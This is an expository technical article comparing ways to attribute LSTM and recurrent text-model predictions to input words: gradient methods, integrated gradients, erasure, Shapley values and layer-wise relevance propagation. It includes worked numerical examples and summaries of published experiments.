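# Attributing the predictions of LSTMs and other recurrent text models to their input words

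## Recurrent text models and the question of which words drove a prediction

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a running state from each element to the next. For text, it takes in a sentence word by word and turns the final state into a prediction, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Most attribution research on recurrent text models has studied the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Input attribution gives each input word a number for how much it contributed to one such prediction.

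Attributions have practical uses. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, give the example of a blogger who may need to know which words led a system to remove their post as offensive. Developers can also use attributions to find a model's mistakes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, attributed a question classifier's outputs to the words of the questions and found that the name "charles" pushed the model towards expecting a yes-or-no answer.

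A trained network has weights, and for each sentence it computes a long chain of intermediate values. None of these numbers directly gives a word's contribution to the prediction. Researchers have to define "contribution" before they can compute it from that chain, and they have defined it in different ways.

### From words to a class score

The network takes numbers as input, so each word in its vocabulary has a word vector (also called an embedding), a list of numbers that training adjusts. A sentence of $T$ words becomes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The sentiment model analysed in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) uses 60 numbers per word. Larger models use several hundred.

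An LSTM keeps two vectors as it moves along the sentence: the cell state $c_t$, which is its internal memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, a filtered version of that memory. Both start at zero. At each word the network computes six quantities, here in the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
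o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$ come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

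The first three lines produce the input gate $i_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ and the output gate $o_t$. The fourth line produces the candidate content $g_t$. The fifth line scales the old memory by the forget gate, scales the candidate content by the input gate, and adds the two. The sixth line squashes the memory and scales it by the output gate, which gives the hidden state. If an entry of the forget gate stays at 0.95 for ten words, about 60% of the old content in the corresponding memory entry survives, compared with about 0.1% if it stays at 0.5. An LSTM can therefore carry a feature of an early word over a long stretch of text, or drop it.

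Every gate in an LSTM depends on both the current word and the hidden state computed from earlier words. A word can therefore affect the prediction both by supplying content and by changing the gates that scale the content of other words. Most disputes about attribution in LSTMs stem from this effect on the gates.

After the last word, a linear layer turns the final hidden state $h_T$ into one class score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

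$$
s_k = w_k \cdot h_T + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}
$$

Explaining the probability $p_k$ can give different results from explaining the class score $s_k$, because the scores of all classes appear in the denominator of the probability. A word can therefore raise the probability of "positive" just by lowering the score for "negative". Poerner and colleagues suspect that this mixing of evidence caused some of the differences they measured on two-class restaurant reviews. The methods that matter most here explain the class score.

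Two variants of the LSTM appear often in the experiments. One, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), has no separate cell state. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) defines the new hidden state as a blend of the old one and a candidate, $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, where the update gate $z_t$ sets the proportions. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. A reset gate scales the old state used to compute the candidate. The GRU is simpler than the LSTM, but it still multiplies signals by gates, so it poses the same difficulty for attribution.

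A bidirectional LSTM consists of two separate LSTMs, one of which processes the sentence in reverse. The linear layer receives their concatenated final hidden states, so the class score is the sum of a contribution from each direction plus the bias, and a word's attribution is the sum of its attributions from the two directions.

### What people want from an attribution

An attribution method takes a trained network, a sentence and a chosen class, and returns one number per word. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) describes this number as the word's importance for or against the class. Since a word enters the network as a vector, most methods score each entry of the vector and then add up the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues define every attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information.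 They argue that people who blame a cause for an outcome already have in mind what would have happened without the cause.

Researchers claim several properties for their methods, and some of these claims are stronger than others. One property is sign, meaning that a positive score should mark a word as evidence for the class and a negative score should mark it as evidence against. A related property is class-specificity, which allows "dull" to score high for "negative" and below zero for "positive" in the same sentence. Murdoch and colleagues object to the use of attention weights, which some networks compute to draw more on certain positions in the text, because the weights may hint at a word's importance but do not show which class it supports.

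Conservation means that the attributions, plus any share assigned to bias terms, add up to the class score. For methods that use a baseline, the corresponding property is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. When completeness holds, an attribution of 0.4 represents 0.4 units of score. Conservation alone is a weak requirement, because a rule that assigned the whole score to the first word of every sentence would satisfy it.

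Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computed, and it is the property researchers want. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An attribution can have either property without the other. Poerner and colleagues noticed that the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in a group about electronics. A classifier has probably learned the name as a sign of electronics, so a faithful method should mark it. One method they ran did mark it, but the human annotator did not.

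Agreement with human judgement is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a measurable benefit to users is poor evidence. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

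They also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. In their view, strict faithfulness is out of reach because an explanation is simpler than the computation it summarises and must therefore be wrong on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They also point out that every heat map of words assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption is doubtful for an LSTM, since an earlier word can change how much of a later word's signal gets through a gate.

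### Three views of a contribution

Erasure measures a word's contribution as the change in the class score when the word is removed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and measures the contribution as the share that reaches the word. Contextual decomposition (CD) measures it as the part of the final hidden state, and so of the score, that a word or phrase produces by itself.

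In a purely linear model, the score is a sum of weights times inputs, so removing an input, tracing its share of the sum and isolating its part of the sum all give weight times input. The three views differ only where the network passes a value through $\sigma$ or $\tanh$ or multiplies one value by another, and an LSTM does both at every word.

### Gradient methods

Most comparisons also include methods that use the gradient, which is the slope of the class score with respect to each entry of each word vector. Software for training networks already computes gradients, so these methods take little computation and require no knowledge of the architecture.

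The squared gradient, also known as sensitivity analysis, adds up the squared slopes for word $t$ over the entries $d$ of its vector:

$$
R_t = \sum_d \left( \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right)^2
$$

Gradient-based sensitivity analysis treats a word as important if a small change to its vector would change the score a lot. The attributions add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the score. They are also never negative, so they cannot separate words for the class from words against it. In a 2017 study, Arras and colleagues listed the words that this method ranked highest for the class "very positive" over 2,210 test sentences, and the list included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

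Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the entry before adding up:

$$
R_t = \sum_d \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, x_{t,d}
$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains that this method assumes the network can be treated as a linear model whose score is its value at zero plus the sum of these products. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) likewise describes the method as a first-order approximation with an all-zero baseline. The method therefore assumes that the slope at the actual sentence stays the same all the way to zero.

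That assumption fails when a function saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an input of 2 the output is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline, so the input made a difference. But the function is flat at 2, so both the slope and the attribution are zero. Sigmoid gates and $\tanh$ units flatten out in a similar way, though their slopes never quite reach zero.

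Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$
R_t = \sum_d (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_k\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha
$$

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses all-zero word vectors as the baseline for integrated gradients. In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over steps along the line from the baseline to the input, then checks that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two. Usually 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of that difference, but the paper used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was so strongly nonlinear. Murdoch and colleagues had more trouble applying the method to LSTMs for sentiment. They needed long experimentation and advice from the method's inventors, and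 numerical problems still made the output unusable for roughly 6% of their Yelp reviews.

The case for integrated gradients is mainly axiomatic. The method satisfies completeness, and it gives zero to any input that does not affect the function. It also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path from baseline to input, the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that such results strengthen the case but adds that the method still rests on assumptions, since each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which another method divides the credit differently. The function returns the smaller of two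 inputs, which are 1 and 3, each with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, gives each input a half. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

Implementation invariance is also open to dispute. The argument for it is that two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, and attributions should not depend on which run was used. Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of small networks to show that relevance propagation violates this requirement. But if a faithful attribution must reflect the steps of the computation, two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps might well deserve different attributions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the opposite idea, that models with the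 same predictions must share the same reasoning, as one of the unproven assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness.

### A worked example: "not good"

The following network is constructed for illustration and comes from no experiment. It has a single unit and reads the two words "not good". The word "not" leaves a hidden state $h = 1$. Without the word $h$ would be 0, and in between it grows in proportion to the word's vector. At "good" the signal is $g = 0.8$, which is likewise proportional to that word's vector and 0 without it. The input gate depends only on $h$ and equals $\sigma(2 - 4h)$. The forget gate is 0, so no earlier memory survives. To keep the sums short, the output gate and the last $\tanh$ are left out, and the score for "positive" is gate times signal:

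$$
s = \sigma(2 - 4h) \times g
$$

With "not", the gate is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$ and the score is $0.119 \times 0.8 = 0.095$. Without it, the gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the score is $0.881 \times 0.8 = 0.705$. The word "not" affects the score only by nearly closing the gate on "good".

The slope of the score with respect to $g$ is the gate itself, 0.119. With respect to $h$ it is $-4 \times 0.119 \times 0.881 \times 0.8 = -0.336$. If one treats $h$ and $g$ as the inputs, the gradient methods give these attributions:

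| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | −0.336 | 0.095 | −0.241 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −0.305 | 0.400 | 0.095 |

The squared gradient ranks "not" far above "good" and doesn't show that "not" counts against the class. Its values also depend on the scale of the inputs. If the vector for "good" were the single number 1, with a weight of 0.8 to produce the same signal, the attribution of "good" would drop from 0.014 to 0.009 even though the network would behave the same way. This rescaling would not affect the other two methods.

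Gradient times input gives the words the correct signs, but its attributions sum to −0.241, while the score is +0.095. The integrated gradients attributions do sum to the score, because the score at the baseline is 0. Integrated gradients assigns 0.400 to "good" because the gate falls from 0.881 to 0.119 as both words fade in from zero, averaging 0.5, and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.400$. This attribution therefore depends on gate values that occur only at partly faded inputs, which no actual sentence contains.

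A more sensitive gate makes the saturation problem visible. With $12h$ in place of $4h$, "not" shuts the gate almost completely. The score is now below 0.0001, whereas it would still be 0.705 without "not". Gradient times input assigns "not" only −0.0004, because a gate so close to zero hardly responds to small changes in $h$. Integrated gradients assigns −0.142 to "not" and 0.142 to "good", because part of its path runs through the region where the gate is still closing.

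## Erasure: the change in the score when a word is removed

Integrated gradients relies on partly faded words, whereas erasure compares only two inputs: the whole sentence and the sentence without the word. One runs the network on both and subtracts:

$$
R_t = s_k(x) - s_k(x_{\setminus t})
$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without word $t$. The attribution is positive if removing the word lowers the class score. Researchers also call this procedure leave-one-out.

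The main argument for erasure is that it answers a question people can state in plain words. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe explanations as a way to answer counterfactual questions about what the output would be if the input were different. An attribution of 2 for a word means that the score was 2 lower when the model ran without it. Anyone who can run the model can repeat the check without first accepting a theory of how credit flows through a network.

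Erasure also needs only the model's outputs. It therefore works on a model whose interface returns only scores, and it has the implementation invariance that Sundararajan and colleagues require. The same procedure applies to an LSTM, a GRU or a network without recurrence. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to large language models by removing passages from the prompt and measuring the change in the log-probability of the response. The paper describes this notion of importance as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable.

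*Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts a large family of methods by three choices: how to remove an input, which quantity to observe, and how to summarise the results. Removing a word cleanly is difficult because a zero vector or a gap may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The choices of quantity and summary also strongly affect the attributions, even when words are removed in the same way.

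### Erasing vector entries, hidden units and words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single entries of word vectors, single hidden units and whole words from trained text models. They measured the model's error on an example $e$ with correct label $c$ as $S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$. This is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The importance of an item $d$ is the average relative change in $S$ over a set $E$ of examples, where $\neg d$ marks the run without the item:

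$$
I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg d) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}
$$

The paper prints the numerator the other way round, but only this order gives the helpful words in its results their positive scores.

Because $S$ can't be negative, dividing by $S(e,c)$ means that a harmful word's score can't fall below −1, while a helpful word's score has no upper limit. The division also inflates scores when the model was already confident. If removing a word cuts the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35, the word's importance is about 103. Nearly the same proportional cut, from 0.60 to 0.21, gives an importance of about 2.

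The formula uses the score of the correct label, even when the model chose a different one. As *Explaining by Removing* points out, a measure of this kind shows whether an input makes the prediction more or less correct. In a misclassified review, the word that caused the mistake will therefore usually have a negative score. Explaining why the model gave its answer would require using the predicted label instead.

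Li and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks on eight tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and predicting how common a word is. They then set each of the 50 entries in the word vectors to zero, one at a time. With GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained vectors, entry 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, entry 26 dominated instead. Importance spread across most of the remaining entries only after they removed both. The size of the two entries correlates with word frequency ($R^2$ of 0.55 and 0.27), so the networks apparently relied on how common a word is.

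The networks didn't need to use these entries, however. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy was 0.912 with all entries, 0.915 without entry 31 and 0.914 without either entry. A high erasure score therefore shows that one particular trained network uses an entry, but not that the task requires it.

Scores for hidden units were generally lower and more even in the higher layers. Li and colleagues take this to mean that information there is spread over many units, so removing any one of them does not change the decision. If so, a unit can carry useful information and still have a low erasure score, as long as other units carry the same information.

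For whole words they used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with a sentiment label on every phrase. They compared a plain recurrent network (RNN) without gates, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reached 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% accuracy at placing sentences in five classes. These are the importance scores for some of the words they report, averaged over the test examples that contain the word:

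| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.463 | 5.593 | 0.742 |
| worst | 7.739 | 4.698 | 0.967 |
| excellent | 6.835 | 4.883 | 1.859 |
| hated | 6.557 | 3.512 | 4.338 |
| disaster | 3.728 | 3.362 | 0.021 |
| love | 1.678 | 1.786 | 0.999 |

Removing a sentiment word generally affects the bidirectional LSTM most and the plain RNN least, although "hated" and "love" are exceptions. The top word for both LSTMs, "masterpiece", scored 104 in the bidirectional model, 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the plain RNN. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help the LSTMs focus on words that indicate sentiment. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence because a more confident model gets higher scores for the same proportional loss of probability, and the more accurate models may have been more confident.

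Negative scores help find errors because they mark words whose removal would have made the correct label more probable. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a negative review, the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the bidirectional LSTM. If the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.05, a score of −0.90 would mean that deleting the word raised it to 0.74. Li and colleagues sorted such cases into patterns. Some sentiment words describe the plot or the audience and express no opinion of the film, and others are part of something the reviewer wished for ("i should be enjoying this"). Some are insults used as praise, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and others appear in concessions, such as the one about Michelle Williams.

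### The smallest set of words that flips a prediction

A prediction may rest on a long passage, in which case removing any one word changes little. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal changes the label $L_e$ that the model gives to a text $e$:

$$
\min_D |D| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e
$$

This search is about the label the model itself chose, so it explains the actual decision. But a text of $N$ words has $2^N$ possible sets of words. The hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has more than $10^{36}$ sets, far too many to try.

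They approximated the search with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A second model, the policy, looks at each word's representation inside the classifier and decides whether to remove the word ($z_t = 1$) or keep it ($z_t = 0$). The classifier itself stays fixed and labels whatever words remain. The policy then receives this reward, where the outer sum runs over the sentences $s$ of the text:

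$$
R(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}(L_{e-D} \neq L_e) \; - \; \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|
$$

The first term is zero unless the label changes. If the label changes after two words are removed, the term is 0.5, and if it takes ten words, the term is 0.1. The second term is a regularizer that subtracts $\gamma$ for every switch between keeping and removing within a sentence. Removing four neighbouring words from the middle of a sentence subtracts $2\gamma$, while removing four scattered words subtracts $8\gamma$, so the policy learns to remove phrases. During training, Li and colleagues sampled sequences of decisions and raised the probability of those whose reward exceeded an estimated baseline.

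The reviews came from TripAdvisor and had separate ratings from 1 to 5 for different aspects of the hotel. For each of four aspects (value, rooms, service and location), Li and colleagues picked the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the review's other ratings. They explained a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences. The policy had to erase more words to change the LSTM's prediction than the memory network's, and for the LSTM it sometimes erased passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better model.

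The evidence for this comparison is a set of sample reviews, so its strength is hard to judge. The LSTM was weak, with 29.8% accuracy on the rooms rating against 39.4% for the memory network. It may have guessed the rooms rating from the general tone of a review. If so, the deleted passages about service or location would faithfully explain a poor model. Those deletions could also be a failure of the policy, which only approximates the smallest set.

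### Hidden states, scores and probabilities

One can also measure the effect of a removal inside the network. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, delete word $i$ from sentence $S$, close the gap, and compare the directions of the two final hidden states:

$$
\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)
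$$

They tested this omission score on two GRUs that share word vectors and process photograph captions. One predicts features of the photograph and the other predicts the next word. In the image network, nouns scored highest, followed by adjectives, then verbs and function words. Removing "pizza" from a caption changed the best-matching photograph from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes. The next-word network spread its scores more evenly and was relatively more sensitive to determiners and prepositions. Scores also depended on context, and in the image network some words scored high as the subject of a caption but low as the second item in a pair joined by "and".

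Kádár and colleagues point out that the score also works for LSTMs and bidirectional networks. But it has no sign and isn't specific to a class. A word may turn the hidden state towards any class, or in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores. The cosine also doesn't depend on the length of the hidden state. If removing a word halved every entry of the hidden state, the omission score would be 0, even though every class score, apart from its bias, would be halved.

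To measure a word's effect on one class, researchers compare the model's output for that class with and without the word. Arras and colleagues define one version of occlusion with differences in class score and another with differences in probability. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses the fall in the model's confidence when a word is removed. When a prediction is very confident, removing a word can change the score substantially but barely change the probability. In a two-class model where the other class has a score of 0, a fall in the score from 10 to 6 lowers the probability by only about 0.002, while a fall from 2 to −2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.12.

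Erasure is slow compared with gradient methods because it takes one run for the full text and one more for each word. Each run processes the whole text, so the work grows with the square of the length. Arras and colleagues contrast this with relevance propagation, which needs one forward and one backward pass. For a 120-word hotel review, erasure takes about 14,500 word-steps and relevance propagation takes 240. A one-directional LSTM can skip roughly half of the erasure steps by reusing the states from before the removed word, and computing time is rarely a serious obstacle for a single sentence. But for a language model with a long context, *AttriBoT* warns that erasure can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response. The extra computation may be worthwhile for LSTMs, since *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) used deletion tests to assess methods for finding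 influential words and lists occlusion among the good ones.

### "Not good" under erasure

In the small network constructed for "not good", removing "not" raises the score from 0.095 to 0.705, so the attribution of "not" is −0.609 (computed before rounding). Replacing "good" with a zero vector leaves no signal, so the score is 0 and the attribution of "good" is 0.095.

Both signs are sensible, and saturation of the gate is not a problem here. In the version with the more sensitive gate, gradient times input gave "not" a score of only −0.0004, while erasure gives it −0.705, because erasure compares actual outputs and does not use the slope.

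But the two attributions add up to −0.514, while the score is 0.095. To see why, write $v$ for the score when only the listed words are present. Then $v(\text{good}) = 0.705$, $v(\text{not}) = 0$ and $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The interaction is whatever the pair adds beyond its separate parts:

$$
v(\text{not, good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\varnothing) = -0.609
$$

Erasing either "not" or "good" removes this interaction, so each word's score includes the full −0.609 and the sum of the scores counts it twice. The interaction lowers the score of "good" from 0.705 to 0.095.

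A supporter of erasure can accept this. The score would have been 0.609 higher without "not" and 0.095 lower without "good", and these changes don't have to add up. Arras and colleagues list the total that each method distributes among the words, but leave the entry for occlusion blank. The drawback is that one can't use erasure to say what fraction of a score a word accounts for.

### When either of two words is enough

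Counting an interaction twice distorts the scores more when two words carry the same evidence. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so erasure gives each a score of zero, although together they produce the whole output.

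Ordinary writing is full of such redundancy. The UT Austin slides demonstrate erasure on the sentence "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible". Suppose either "not great" or "terrible" is enough for a classifier to give the sentence the full score for "negative". Erasing "terrible" then changes nothing, so it gets the same attribution as "movie". The more often a reviewer repeats a judgement, the less the score changes when any single word is erased, and in a very repetitive review every word could appear unimportant.

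The supporter's earlier answer is less convincing here. Neither expression made a difference by itself, but a person who asks which words drove the prediction wants to tell "terrible" from "movie". Erasure gives both words a score of zero, although only "terrible" carries evidence.

One remedy is to remove several neighbouring words at once. Poerner and colleagues take every window of $N$ consecutive words that contains word $t$, remove each window in turn, and average the changes in the class score:

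$$
R_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big[ s_k(x) - s_k(x_{\setminus \text{window } j}) \big]
$$

Erasing windows takes hardly more runs than erasing single words, because neighbouring words share windows, but it blurs the result. With windows of three words, a neutral word next to a decisive one receives two thirds of the decisive word's effect. Windows help only when the redundant words are close together. In the UT Austin sentence, a window would need to span 8 of the 12 words and punctuation marks to remove both "not great" and "terrible". Erasing phrases can also yield interaction scores, but Murdoch and colleagues found that the scores for positive and negative negations overlapped around zero.

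The smallest flipping set handles redundant evidence at any distance, because it must contain enough words to remove both pieces of evidence. However, finding it requires a search, and the result shows only which words are in the set, not the size or sign of each word's effect. *Explaining by Removing* describes methods for the reverse problem, finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough by itself to keep the output high. If either of two words is enough, the smallest flipping set contains both, while the smallest sufficient set contains only one, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

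Shapley values, which come from game theory, take the most thorough approach. They average a word's effect over every subset $A$ of the other words in a text of $T$ words:

$$
\phi_t = \sum_{A} \frac{|A|!\,(T - |A| - 1)!}{T!} \big[ v(A \cup \{t\}) - v(A) \big]
$$

This is the same as adding the words in every possible order and averaging the change in score when word $t$ arrives. The values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and the score with every word removed. *Explaining by Removing* notes that they are the only attributions with several desirable properties. Here are the results for the "not good" network and for two simple cases with two words:

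| Case | Score | Erasure | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | 0.095 | −0.609, 0.095 | −0.305, 0.400 |
| The same, with the more sensitive gate | 0.000 | −0.705, 0.000 | −0.352, 0.352 |
| Either word is enough | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For two words, Shapley values split the interaction equally between the words. In the first row they match integrated gradients, but only because the gate's average value between the baseline and the sentence happens to equal the average of its two end values. With the more sensitive gate, integrated gradients gives "good" 0.142, while Shapley values give it 0.352.

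Exact Shapley values require the score for all $2^T$ subsets, which is over a million runs for a sentence of 20 words, compared with 21 for plain erasure. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the words. Using 200 orders takes about 4,000 runs, but the attributions become estimates with some noise. Shapley values also rely on inputs with many words missing. The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so in a 20-word sentence, half the weight in a word's attribution falls on inputs that contain at most nine of the other 19 words. These inputs are far less natural than a sentence with one word removed.

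The last two rows of the table show another drawback of Shapley values, which are the same whether either word alone would be enough or the model needs both. Plain erasure gives each word a score of zero in the first case and one in the second. The erasure score is more useful to someone who wants to know whether deleting "terrible" would change the prediction, even though it is zero.

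## Relevance propagation: passing the score back through the network

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 for image classifiers. Unlike erasure, which runs the network on altered inputs, LRP uses only the values the network computed for the actual sentence. After a forward pass, it starts from the class score and works back layer by layer. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied.

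Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains the idea with a worker who has two jobs and pays tax on her total income. To add some figures, suppose she earns 600 from one job and 400 from the other, pays nothing on the first 500 and 40% on the rest. She keeps 800. The first job supplied 60% of her gross pay, so LRP assigns 480 to that job and 320 to the second. Erasure scores each job by how much less she would keep without it. She would keep 400 without the first job and 560 without the second, so the scores are 400 and 240, which add up to 640 rather than 800.

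The split into 480 and 320 fully answers the question of where the 800 came from. The erasure figures describe two other situations, in which she has only one job and pays tax at a different average rate. The case for relevance propagation is that an explanation of a prediction should account for the score the network actually produced, and that the forward pass records how the network produced it. The method works back through that pass without removing any words from the sentence.

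Redundant evidence is also less of a problem for LRP than for erasure. When a unit caps the sum of two inputs at 1 and both inputs are 1, erasure gives each input a score of zero, while LRP gives each 0.5 because each supplied half of the sum.

A single forward and backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden unit and every word. Because the relevance scores are additive, one can also sum them over a phrase or over all words with the same grammatical role, which is one reason Hao gives for choosing the method.

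### The epsilon rule

In a linear layer, unit $j$ has the value $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. Input $i$ supplied the term $z_i w_{ij}$, so its share of the unit's relevance is that term divided by $z_j$. An input usually feeds several units, and its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them:

$$
R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j
$$

The stabilizer $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. Arras and colleagues set it to 0.001 in their 2017 sentiment experiments.

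As an example, take a unit with inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.4, and relevance 2. The inputs supply 1.5 and −0.8. The table shows how the rule divides the relevance for two different biases:

| Recipient | Bias 0.3, unit value 1.0 | Bias −0.691, unit value 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 2.997 | 300.0 |
| Second input | −1.598 | −160.0 |
| Bias | 0.599 | −138.2 |
| Stabilizer | 0.002 | 0.2 |
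| Total | 2.000 | 2.0 |

The bias and the stabilizer each absorb some of the relevance. The bias's share goes no further because no word feeds into a bias, and the stabilizer's share is usually tiny. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* compares the rule to Kirchhoff's law for electric current, under which the charge that flows into a junction must flow out again, but the words' relevance adds up to the full score only when these two shares are included.

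In the right-hand column the terms almost cancel, so the rule divides by a very small number and the inputs receive 300 and −160 out of a relevance of 2. This happens even though conservation holds. A larger stabilizer of $\epsilon = 0.2$ would shrink these values to 14.4 and −7.7, but it would absorb 1.9 of the 2.

Arras and colleagues also tried dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs, which makes conservation exact. In the left-hand column, this would give each input about 0.3 more, including any input with a value of 0, which contributed nothing. This variant did slightly worse in their deletion test, and they recommend leaving the share with the bias.

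How much relevance a bias receives can depend on how the network is built, even when the function is the same. For example, the capped sum of two inputs can also be written as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the inner unit is 0 and the output comes entirely from the constant 1, so the constant receives all the relevance and the inputs receive none. LRP now gives the same result as erasure: neither input mattered.

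Activation functions such as $\tanh$ are simpler because each has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through unchanged. The function changes the size of its input but not the proportions that came from earlier neurons. Even a saturated $\tanh$, which almost blocks a gradient, passes all its relevance back.

### One LSTM step in reverse

Hao writes out the backward pass that Arras and colleagues devised for LSTMs. In the notation used so far, with the stabilizer omitted and all divisions taken entry by entry, it runs as follows from the last word $T$:

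1. **From the class score to the hidden state.** The score is $w_k \cdot h_T + b_k$, and its relevance is the score itself. Entry $d$ of the hidden state therefore receives exactly what it supplied, $R(h_{T,d}) = w_{k,d}\, h_{T,d}$, and the bias keeps $b_k$.
2. **From the hidden state to the cell state.** Since $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, this step runs through a gate and an activation function. The output gate receives nothing and the $\tanh$ passes everything on, so $R(c_T) = R(h_T)$.
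3. **From the cell state to new content and old memory.** The cell state is a sum with no bias, which the epsilon rule divides:

$$
R(i_T \odot g_T) = \frac{i_T \odot g_T}{c_T} \odot R(c_T), \qquad \frac{f_T \odot c_{T-1}}{c_T} \odot R(c_T) \;\text{ goes to } c_{T-1}
$$

4. **From new content to the candidate.** The input gate receives nothing, so $R(g_T) = R(i_T \odot g_T)$.
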